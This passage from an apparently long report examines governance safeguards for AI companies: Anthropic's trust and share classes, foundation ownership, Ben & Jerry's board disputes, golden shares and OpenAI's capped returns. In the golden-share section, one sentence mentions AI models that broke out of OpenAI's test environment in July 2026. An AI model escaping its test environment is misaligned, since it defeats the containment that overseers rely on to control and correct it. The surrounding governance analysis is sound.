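- Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND
- Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher
- Zach Robinson, who was then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

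Only Shah, the chair, remains. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined Shah by the summer of 2026. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. One seat was empty when Anthropic listed its shares.

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. They must tell a committee of Anthropic's board in advance, but they don't need its approval. The current trustees know a lot about public health, defense, finance and science, but none is mainly an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. This mix of expertise may suit a trust whose main job is choosing directors, but it is a handicap if the trustees ever have to judge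 for themselves whether management is right about a dangerous model.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic created a second center of power when it went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the offering to investors, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
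| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects most of the directors but has no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the charitable fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

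The founders keep 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the founders' company votes. A majority of the founders decides how to cast that vote. If they can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve new, extra votes for the founders. People who bought shares in November knew the terms, so they can't say that Anthropic changed a promise without telling them.

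Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, but their Class N shares give them no say in who sits on the board. Their influence comes from contracts instead. Anthropic has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Some suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean anyone has used them to apply pressure.

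Even trustees who can ignore the share price have to consider bills of this size. The offering and a private sale alongside it left Anthropic with about $117 billion, so it could probably survive a pause of some months, but it might not survive the years-long pause that its old safety policy could have required.

### Who elects the seven directors

Reports disagree about who controls one of the seven board seats. According to Ortutay, the trust has three seats and the other shareholders have three. The trust nominates the seventh director but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Others, including Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, simply count four seats for the trust.

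Both counts are right. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four directors, one of whom needs an additional approval.

| Seats | Who elects them | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | None |
| 1 | The trust | The nominating committee must consent to an appointment or removal |
| 3 | Class F and Class A shareholders voting together | None, and the founders' 50.1% decides the result |

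Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, hold two of the shareholders' seats. In September, the company had not yet named the person who would hold the third, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report.

Suppose the trustees decided that management was about to release a dangerous model, and the founders disagreed. The trustees could replace three directors by themselves. They would need a fourth vote for a majority, and if the director in the conditional seat sided with the founders, the trustees could not remove them without the committee's consent. If the seat were empty, the committee could refuse every candidate and leave the board split three to three. The chief executive would then decide, if the listed company has kept the old rule on ties.

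The condition could also work against the founders. Neither side can easily remove a sitting director, so the right person could become an independent tie-breaker. Much depends on who the director is when a dispute begins.

The trust's power helps explain how a founder came to sit on the committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors on a nominating committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, which can block the trust's fourth director.

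Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board. It has kept that promise literally, but a seat gives the trust less control if filling it requires the other side's consent. loops mentions no such requirement in the charter that applied before the listing, although an unpublished voting agreement between Anthropic and the trust may already have contained one. If the requirement was new, it was a reinterpretation of the original promise.

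### How long the founders keep control, and who can amend the trust

The founders lose their share once their company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The seven founders have worked together since 2021 and most are in mid-career, so their control could last for decades.

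When it ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover, since a buyer would need more than one annual meeting to replace a majority of directors. They also make a company less responsive to its shareholders, which is why most large American companies have given them up. The trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

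Anthropic's trust may not keep its powers. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change them under the original terms. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees, though the size of the required supermajority would grow over time. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and defended it by arguing that nobody gets such a structure right on the first try.

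*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the shareholders' ability to overrule the trustees undermines the whole arrangement. Anthropic had not published the trust's terms, so outsiders couldn't tell how many votes an override would take. Nor had it shown that the trustees could do anything the shareholders disliked. In a later review of the company's charter, loops found no way to override the trust. The only provision for converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had still not published in October 2026.

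Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule the trust. If so, a power that once belonged mainly to investors has passed to insiders. Public shareholders hold at most 49.9% of the general vote and can do little without the founders.

Giving employees a say in this decision could protect the trust or endanger it. Some joined Anthropic for its mission and might refuse to help dismantle its main safeguard, which the founders can't do without them. But many also own stock, which could give them a financial reason to support the change. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023, but Anthropic's employees could side with the founders just by voting.

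The trust mainly restrains the people who manage Anthropic, but they hold the largest share of the power to amend it.

### Too weak or too strong

Anthropic argues for founder control on the grounds that its founders care about the mission more reliably than the stock market does. Its filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. It cites income the company has passed up, such as from image and video generators, which it chose not to build so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Founder control also spreads power among seven people, whereas Elon Musk alone controls the votes at SpaceX.

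Such arrangements have not clearly hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can usually demand extra votes only when investors are eager to buy, so the companies with several classes of stock may have been more promising to begin with.

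Some critics doubt that the trust could stop anything. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't determine directors' or managers' everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

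Others worry that people with such powers may do too much. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such trustees "agents without principals", since nobody they are supposed to serve can replace them. A company can pay a manager for higher profits, but it can't reward a trustee for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure how well the trustee has done. These trustees may therefore harm both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter think this happened at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI, where many of the most cautious researchers left after the directors failed to remove Sam Altman.

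Two cases are a small sample, and the second is open to dispute because WilmerHale's review found that safety concerns did not drive Altman's dismissal. Ben & Jerry's arrangement also worked quietly for about two decades before it failed.

By Fried and Reiter's reasoning, Anthropic's failsafe makes the trust less likely to do serious damage but also less likely to achieve its purpose. When they wrote in May 2026, they believed investors controlled the failsafe. Now that insiders have more control over it, it protects investors less from the trustees but still limits what the trustees can do for the public. Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at only one or two companies do little for society, because rivals without guardians will take up whatever those companies turn down.

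No publicly known dispute with the founders has tested the trust. Until one does, the best evidence comes from companies that trusts or foundations have owned for longer.

### What Danish foundations have achieved

In Denmark, foundations control some of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Typically, a founder permanently gave the foundation a controlling stake. The foundation has no owners, and it usually holds ordinary shares as well as votes, so it can spend the dividends on research or charity.

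Economic theory suggests that foundation-owned companies should do badly, because nobody who controls them can keep the profit. In 2004, Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other companies listed there and found that the foundation-owned ones performed no worse. In 2018, Thomsen and three co-authors reported that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than companies with other owners.

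These comparisons can't show that foundation ownership caused the difference, because founders are more likely to endow a foundation with a company that is already profitable and needs little outside money. Such a company would probably have lasted longer under any owner. Measuring survival also favors foundation-owned companies. Companies often disappear through acquisition, and a foundation that has promised never to sell removes that risk without improving the business.

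The research still shows that companies can prosper for generations under owners who gain nothing personally from their success, which answers one worry about trusts. It also suggests that these owners are patient. But patience isn't enough to sustain a promise that never brings a financial return, and a promise not to build dangerous but profitable products may never bring one.

Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies. Companies did better financially when the foundation's board kept its distance from the company's management. Anthropic's trustees are fairly distant in this sense because they sit on a separate body, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. However, the Danish result concerns profit, and a distant owner may find it harder to learn that a company is neglecting safety.

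None of these studies measures whether a company kept to a social mission when doing so was expensive. Fried and Reiter suggest why the Danish record may offer little evidence about such cases. They place Novo Nordisk in a group of companies whose controlling foundations want much the same thing as the other investors, so the two rarely have reason for serious conflict. Novo Nordisk's foundation depends on dividends from selling medicines, so it has no reason to want fewer sold.

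### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power openly in 2025. Through a holding company, it owns a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares but controls about three-quarters of the votes. Novo Nordisk had made a fortune from the weight-loss drug Wegovy but then lost ground to Eli Lilly in the United States, and its shares had fallen by more than half from their peak. The foundation thought the board had been too slow to recognize the change in the market.

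The two boards could not agree on how many directors to replace. In October 2025 the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Shareholders elected replacements in November. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, became the company's chair as well.

The dispute shows that a foundation with enough votes can replace a board within weeks. OpenAI's directors had comparable legal power over their chief executive in 2023 but had to reinstate him. The Danish foundation wanted the company to sell more, so the company's staff and other investors had little reason to rebel, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose money. The wording of the two companies' charters probably had little to do with the different outcomes.

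Under its statutes, the foundation must provide a stable basis for the company's business and support science and humanitarian causes. Restoring profits serves both aims, so the foundation acted within its purpose. But the case does not support the hope that a trust will restrain an AI company, because the foundation made the company more commercial, and did so when its own income was at risk.

### Patagonia, the Guardian and the price of independence

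The founder of Patagonia, an American outdoor clothing company, went further than Denmark's founders. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard and his family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust. The other 98%, which carries no votes, went to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. Like Anthropic's trust, Patagonia's has votes without profit, but the company has no outside investors who expect a return. Fried and Reiter put Patagonia in a separate group for this reason, along with the German engineering company Bosch and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

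A frontier AI company can't copy Patagonia's ownership structure. Patagonia could do without investors because it was profitable and needed little new capital, whereas Anthropic has just raised more than $100 billion from them. Patagonia's structure also dates only from 2022, and the trust has not yet had to choose between the company's survival and its principles.

The Scott Trust has a much longer record. The family that owned the Manchester Guardian, now the Guardian, set it up in 1936 to keep the newspaper independent. A company of the same name took over in 2008, and its central purpose is to secure the Guardian's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. The paper has stayed independent for ninety years, while many other papers have closed or passed to rich proprietors.

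In December 2024 the Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian, agreed to sell its Sunday sister paper, the Observer, to the start-up Tortoise Media, despite strikes by journalists at both papers. Many of them believed the trust also had a duty to the Observer. Its managers could reply that the trust's purpose named the Guardian, and that the Observer needed investment they were unwilling to make. The staff had relied on the trust to protect more than its stated purpose covered.

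The Guardian is the most encouraging of these examples of a trust protecting a mission, because independence is a large part of a newspaper's mission. An editor whom no proprietor can dismiss over an unwelcome story already does much of what the founders wanted. Independence does less to keep an AI laboratory to a safety mission, because a laboratory that no outsider can buy or pressure may still race to build a dangerous system if the people inside it believe they should. Anthropic's structure limits the influence of outside shareholders, suppliers and hostile buyers, but it restrains the company's founders least. The public is therefore relying mainly on the judgment of those founders and of a seventh director whom the trust can't choose alone.

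## Golden shares and promises made when a company is sold or listed

A founder's judgment protects a commitment only while the founder stays in charge. When founders sell a company or list its shares, power passes to people who never made the promise that staff, donors or the public relied on. The new owners paid for the company's future earnings, which may be higher without the promise.

### Why new owners gain from breaking old promises

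*Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) explains how a buyer can profit by breaking a company's promises. Staff and suppliers put more into a company if they trust it to reward them later, so shareholders benefit from choosing managers who keep their word. Many of these managers have spent 20 or 30 years rising through the company with the help of the people they later protect. They keep honoring promises that have become expensive, so a buyer can save money by replacing the managers and breaking the promises.

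Some founders, like those of the small laboratory in an earlier example, keep an expensive promise only because they dislike breaking their word. A buyer who never made the promise doesn't share that reluctance, so the promise fails on the day of the sale, even though the temptation to break it and the future loss from doing so are the same as before.

A buyer can gain from breaking even modest promises. Shleifer and Summers describe a firm with a payroll of $70, a yearly profit of $10 and a value of $100. If its managers pay staff 5% more than they need to, profit falls by $3.50 and the firm loses 35% of its value. If they instead waste half the profit on terrible investments, the firm loses about 25% of its value. A buyer may therefore gain more from being slightly tougher on staff than from correcting serious mismanagement. In an AI company, computing power reserved for safety research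 would be a similar target, because computers are a large part of its costs.

Shleifer and Summers' main example is Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA. Icahn paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million for the shares. TWA's pilots, machinists and flight attendants then lost at least $200 million a year in pay. Even discounted at 25% a year and net of the profit share and stock they received in return, their loss came to about $600 million, or one and a half times the premium.

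The economist Bengt Holmström pointed out in a comment published with the paper that one airline is weak evidence. Shleifer and Summers suspect that the takeover made TWA more efficient. They also limit their theory to hostile takeovers, since loyal managers would refuse a deal that betrayed their staff. In the same volume, Charles Brown and James Medoff found that jobs and wages grew after small Michigan companies were sold. Most of those sales were probably friendly.

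Technology founders usually sell willingly. They may trust the buyer, or the price may overcome their reluctance, but once they have the money they have little left to bargain with. A stock market listing shifts control more slowly, without a single buyer taking charge, as early shareholders sell to strangers who then elect the board.

### From a blog post to a binding undertaking

Promises made around a sale or listing differ greatly in legal force.

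| Company | Form of the promise | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2014 | A blog post | None that users could impose |
| Etsy, 2015 | Certification by a nonprofit | Loss of the certificate |
| Cadbury, 2009 | The buyer's statement in a regulated takeover bid | Public criticism by the regulator |
| ARM, 2016 | A binding undertaking to the regulator | A court order |

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion in February 2014, a few weeks after Google bought DeepMind. WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum assured users that nothing would change for them and that no advertisements would interrupt their messages. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook, partly to improve Facebook's advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising.

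In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading merger regulators when it bought WhatsApp. Facebook had told them that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services automatically. The fine was not for breaking a promise to users, and it came to less than 1% of the purchase price.

WhatsApp's founders negotiated better protection for themselves than for their users. If Facebook started making money from WhatsApp in ways they had not approved, they could collect all their remaining shares at once. By co-founder Brian Acton's account, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring such plans. Acton left in 2017 without suing and gave up about $850 million. Advertisements reached WhatsApp in June 2025 in a tab separate from private chats, so Meta, Facebook's parent company, can still argue that they don't interrupt anyone's messages.

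Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, held a B Corp certificate from the nonprofit B Lab when it went public in April 2015. To keep the certificate, it had to become a public benefit corporation. In 2017 an activist investor demanded changes, and the board replaced the chief executive and cut more than a fifth of the staff. That November Etsy announced that it would not convert and would let the certificate lapse. Its share price rose for several years afterward, so investors had little reason to regret the decision. Outsiders could see from the lapse that Etsy had changed, but the certificate gave nobody the power to prevent the change.

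When the American food group Kraft bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury in 2009, it said it believed it could keep the Somerdale factory near Bristol open. Cadbury had planned to close the factory, where about 400 people worked. Kraft won control in February 2010 and announced the closure a week later, saying that Cadbury's move to Poland was too far advanced to reverse.

Britain's Takeover Panel, which regulates bids, accepted that Kraft had sincerely believed its statement but criticized the company for making it without knowing enough about Cadbury's plans. Kraft may therefore have broken its word out of ignorance rather than greed. A buyer who promises to protect a laboratory's safety work before learning what that work costs could make the same mistake.

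The Panel tightened its rules in 2011. It tightened them again in 2015, after the drugmaker Pfizer made disputed promises during a failed bid for AstraZeneca. Bidders can now choose to make a "post-offer undertaking", which must be specific and last for a stated period. The Panel can ask a court to enforce it. A bidder can also merely state its intentions, but it needs reasonable grounds for them.

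The Japanese group SoftBank gave such undertakings when it bought the chip designer ARM for about £24 billion in 2016. It promised to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and to at least double the number of British staff within five years. ARM's British workforce grew from roughly 1,700 at the time of the purchase to about 3,500 when the undertakings ended in September 2021. Six months later, after a planned sale to Nvidia fell through, ARM said it might cut up to 15% of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States.

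SoftBank's promise was about things anyone could count. The buyer of an AI laboratory could similarly promise to employ 200 safety researchers for five years, but nobody could check a promise to listen to them in the same way. The time limit is also a bigger weakness for AI safety than for jobs, because the laboratory may build its most dangerous models after the promise expires.

### What Ben & Jerry's negotiated

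Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, obtained much broader and longer-lasting terms. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in 1978 and kept control after listing it in 1984. By 1999 the shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods giant Unilever bought the company. Fried and Reiter describe how the contracts divided power between Unilever and an 11-member "independent board":

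- Nine of the directors elected their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. Unilever appointed the other two, one of whom was the chief executive.
- The board had "primary responsibility" for preserving and enhancing the company's historical social mission.
- It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably judged to be inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity.
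- It oversaw the company's charitable giving, which had to continue for at least ten years.
- Unilever controlled finance, operations and everything else not given to the board. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting one or two directors.

The contract also stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. The nine directors had no claim on profits, so their power over the trademark resembled a golden share's veto.

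The arrangement seems to have had some effect. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that it conflicted with the social mission. The two sides often disagreed in private, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but no dispute became public for about twenty years.

### How Unilever got around the board

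In May 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. In July the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law did not allow a company to refuse sales in the settlements while selling in Israel. The directors did not want the announcement to mention staying in Israel, but the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line saying that the company would stay "through a different arrangement". The chief executive controlled the staff and therefore the website.

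At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a short period, although it had also reported disappointing results. In June 2022 it settled with the licensee by permanently transferring to it the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board sued, but that August a federal judge refused an injunction because the board had not shown irreparable harm, despite the clause in the contract. The two sides settled in December. Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, with Unilever's consent. It also promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers.

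The settlement soon led to a new dispute. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of charities, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and blocking statements about Gaza. It later accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors had too much power. They say the board hurt Unilever's investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted, because the Israeli licensee ended up with permanent rights. They add that the company's historical mission concerned issues such as sustainability and charity, not the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

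Another reading is that the directors failed because they had too little power to carry out their decision. Unilever transferred the brand rights in Israel over their objection, and the court did not stop it in time. Both sides can also cite the company's mission statement, which commits Ben & Jerry's to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities" but describes the mission as "nonpartisan". In Gibbons's terms, the promise was credible enough to last two decades but too unclear to settle this dispute.

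### Ben & Jerry's in 2026

Greenfield resigned from Ben & Jerry's in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence. In December, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. As the spin-off took place, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to bar directors who had served more than nine years, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The board still had its powers, but the independent directors who were meant to use them were gone, and only Magnum's two appointees remained.

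On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the Ben & Jerry's Foundation sue on the company's behalf. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments continue.

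Days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Cohen said in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the company had appointed them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave it the right governance under the merger agreement. The new directors may prove independent, but the old board disputes the process used to appoint them.

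Ben & Jerry's also signaled that it would replace the foundation. The foundation had received about $5 million a year until Unilever cut off its funding in 2025, citing the trustees' resistance to an audit. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reports that the foundation will suspend operations on December 31, 2026, unless it wins in court. Magnum had told the foundation to leave its offices by July 15, but still calls itself "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

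Magnum accuses Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

In June, Cohen said that Magnum was in the "process of destroying" the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing Trump, while Magnum called Ben & Jerry's a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). Cohen was still campaigning against the owner in December, according to Brady's *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (2026).

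Unilever and Magnum could weaken the promise made in 2000 without deleting it, because between them they controlled the chief executive, the foundation's funding and the bylaws, and the directors' right to sue was doubtful. Still, the promise gave two decades of protection, which is more than WhatsApp's users or the workers at Somerdale received.

### What a golden share can block

A golden share is a share with little or no economic value that carries a veto or other special vote. Its terms list the decisions that need the holder's consent, such as selling the company, moving its headquarters or changing its stated purpose. The terms must also protect the share itself, or other shareholders could vote to remove it. The holder is usually a government, a foundation or a trust.

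A veto over a list of decisions avoids much of the difficulty of defining a mission, because people can tell whether a company is merging with a rival without having to define "safe". The holder also needs no staff to run the business and can ignore most of what the company does.

However, a veto can only preserve what already exists. Its holder can stop a laboratory from closing its safety team, but cannot make the laboratory give the team more computers, hire better people or take the team's advice. Safety work has to be done every day, and a company can neglect it without making any decision that needs the holder's consent. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power it was promised, and a veto on breaking up the team would not have supplied it.

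### Golden shares in privatized companies

The British government kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatized in the 1980s. They typically had a face value of £1 and let ministers block a foreign or hostile takeover. Large bids tested at least three of them.

In 1988 the British government had a special share in the oil company Britoil that would let it outvote anyone who gained control, but it let BP take over after BP gave assurances about investment and jobs in Scotland. In 1989 ministers gave up their share in the carmaker Jaguar more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the company for £1.6 billion. In 1996, however, they said they would use their share in the electricity generator National Power to stop a bid from the American utility Southern Company, and no takeover followed.

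A golden share therefore works only if its holder is willing to use it. Jaguar needed money that Ford could supply, so blocking the sale would have hurt its workers too. The government also had political reasons to let companies be bought and sold freely. The holder of a veto in an AI company could face a similar choice if the company were short of money and its only serious buyer had a poor safety record.

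The European Court of Justice struck down several governments' golden shares in the 2000s because they discouraged investors from other member states. In 2002 it ruled against France's veto over the oil company Elf Aquitaine because the government had not set out precise criteria for using it. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA. A group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA three years later.

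The court did accept Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies. Belgium could oppose only certain decisions about strategic assets, had to act within strict time limits, and had to give reasons that a court could review. These rulings concern powers that governments give themselves, so they would not normally apply to a share that a private company gives to a trust. But Belgium's limits are a useful model because they make a veto harder to abuse and easier for investors to price.

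### The U.S. Steel share

The United States government acquired a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for $14.9 billion. Trump exercises the share's powers while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments take them over afterward. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to cut the roughly $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants before agreed dates.

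The share was first reported to have been used, as a threat, within about three months. U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the plant's 800 or so workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, according to press reports, and the company reversed its decision.

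This case is a partial exception to the rule that a veto can't compel spending. If a company needs consent to stop doing something, it may have to go on paying for it. The veto also keeps the company from reducing the investment it promised in a separate national security agreement. Founders could copy this by writing a measurable commitment into a contract and then giving someone a veto over changes to it. But Lutnick could tell whether steel was moving through Granite City more easily than anyone could tell whether a laboratory was still taking its safety tests seriously.

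The case also shows the risk of giving a golden share to a politician. Trump used his to protect jobs in Illinois, as its terms allowed, but a president with similar powers over an AI company could stop it from withdrawing a product that the military wanted.

### Vetoes in steward-owned companies

Steward ownership is a movement to keep control of a company with the people who run it and prevent them from selling that control for personal gain. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that uses its profits to plant trees and protect the climate, adopted the model in 2018. Its owners gave the Purpose Foundation in Switzerland 1% of the votes and a veto over selling the company or changing its ownership rules. People active in the company hold the other votes but can't take its profits for themselves.

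*Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2023) describes the American version, in which a Delaware public benefit corporation gives all the votes to its managers and all the economic rights to its investors, while an independent foundation holds the vetoes. The arrangement is meant to overcome distrust between investors, who worry that managers will neglect profit, and managers, who worry that investors will neglect the mission.

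A foundation that holds only a veto gets none of the money from a sale, so it has little to gain from approving one. That makes it a better guardian of the company's founding commitments than a founder who would become a billionaire. But it also loses little if it blocks a sale, so investors depend on its judgment.

As far as is publicly known, none of these foundations has had to refuse a large offer. Their vetoes may be deterring bids, since few buyers would spend money on a bid they expect a foundation to block. But most steward-owned companies are small, and Ecosia is worth a tiny fraction of OpenAI or Anthropic. The available tests involve British ministers, who held firm in one of the three cases.

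### A golden share for an AI company

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends that AI companies use their structure and outside entities to lock in their values. A company could do this by giving a golden share to a purpose trust.

OpenAI has something similar, because its foundation must approve a sale or a change of mission. But the foundation also owns a stake in the company that was worth about $130 billion at the 2025 restructuring. If a buyer had then offered 30% more than the company's value, the foundation would have gained $39 billion by agreeing. A purpose trust with one veto share and no financial stake would have gained nothing. Anthropic's trust also has no financial stake, but the special share that Morley and colleagues describe gives it advance notice of certain major decisions, not a veto.

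*AI Governance*, an article from the venture capital firm Variant, warns against accepting a right to be consulted about a release, since the board can listen and then go ahead anyway. It also recommends a mission that a court could measure, such as releasing frontier models only after a named safety evaluation.

The founders would have to decide which events need the trust's consent. A veto over mergers alone would be easy to avoid. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a license to its technology. Microsoft never bought the company, so such a veto would not have applied. A useful golden share would also cover broad licenses, transfers of model weights, sales of major computing assets, and any change to the mission clause or the company's legal form, though it still couldn't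 stop the staff from leaving.

A veto over model releases would address the danger more directly, but it would turn the trust into a regulator. The trustees would need technical staff and reliable information, and would have to make a decision every few months instead of once a decade. The named evaluation would also go out of date, as the tests in Anthropic's early safety policy did. And a veto over releases would not have covered the models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, because they had not been released.

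Ben & Jerry's experience suggests that several other terms matter as much as the list of vetoes. The trust should have its own money, so that the company can't defeat it by cutting off funds. The charter should state that the trust can sue, and the company should need the trust's consent to change the rules on who may serve as a trustee. A court is more likely to enforce a veto over a specific transaction than a general responsibility for the mission, because it can declare a sale made without consent invalid.

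Investors would want protection too, because a trustee with a veto over a trillion-dollar merger could demand money for a favorite cause. Fried and Reiter believe that Ben & Jerry's directors did this. The trust's terms could forbid trustees to accept anything in return for their consent and, as in Belgium, require them to decide quickly and give reasons. Someone outside the company, such as a state attorney general, should be able to sue trustees who ignore those terms.

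With these limits, a golden share could keep a careless buyer from acquiring a careful laboratory. It would do much less to stop a laboratory from becoming careless under its existing owners, which is closer to what critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of. A golden share is easiest to create early, when founders control the company and no buyer is waiting. A listed company would usually have to ask its shareholders to amend the charter. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they would largely be deciding whether to limit their own freedom to sell.

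## Capped returns and limits on paying out profit

A capped return limits what investors may earn and sends any excess to the mission, so once they reach the cap they have no financial reason to push for more profit. A golden share can block a sale but doesn't reduce what investors would earn from it. OpenAI capped its investors' returns from 2019 to 2025. Landlords, building societies, hospitals and health insurers have been subject to related limits for much longer.

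### OpenAI's cap

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said it negotiated each investor's cap in advance and also capped employees' returns. It expected to offer later investors lower multiples. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

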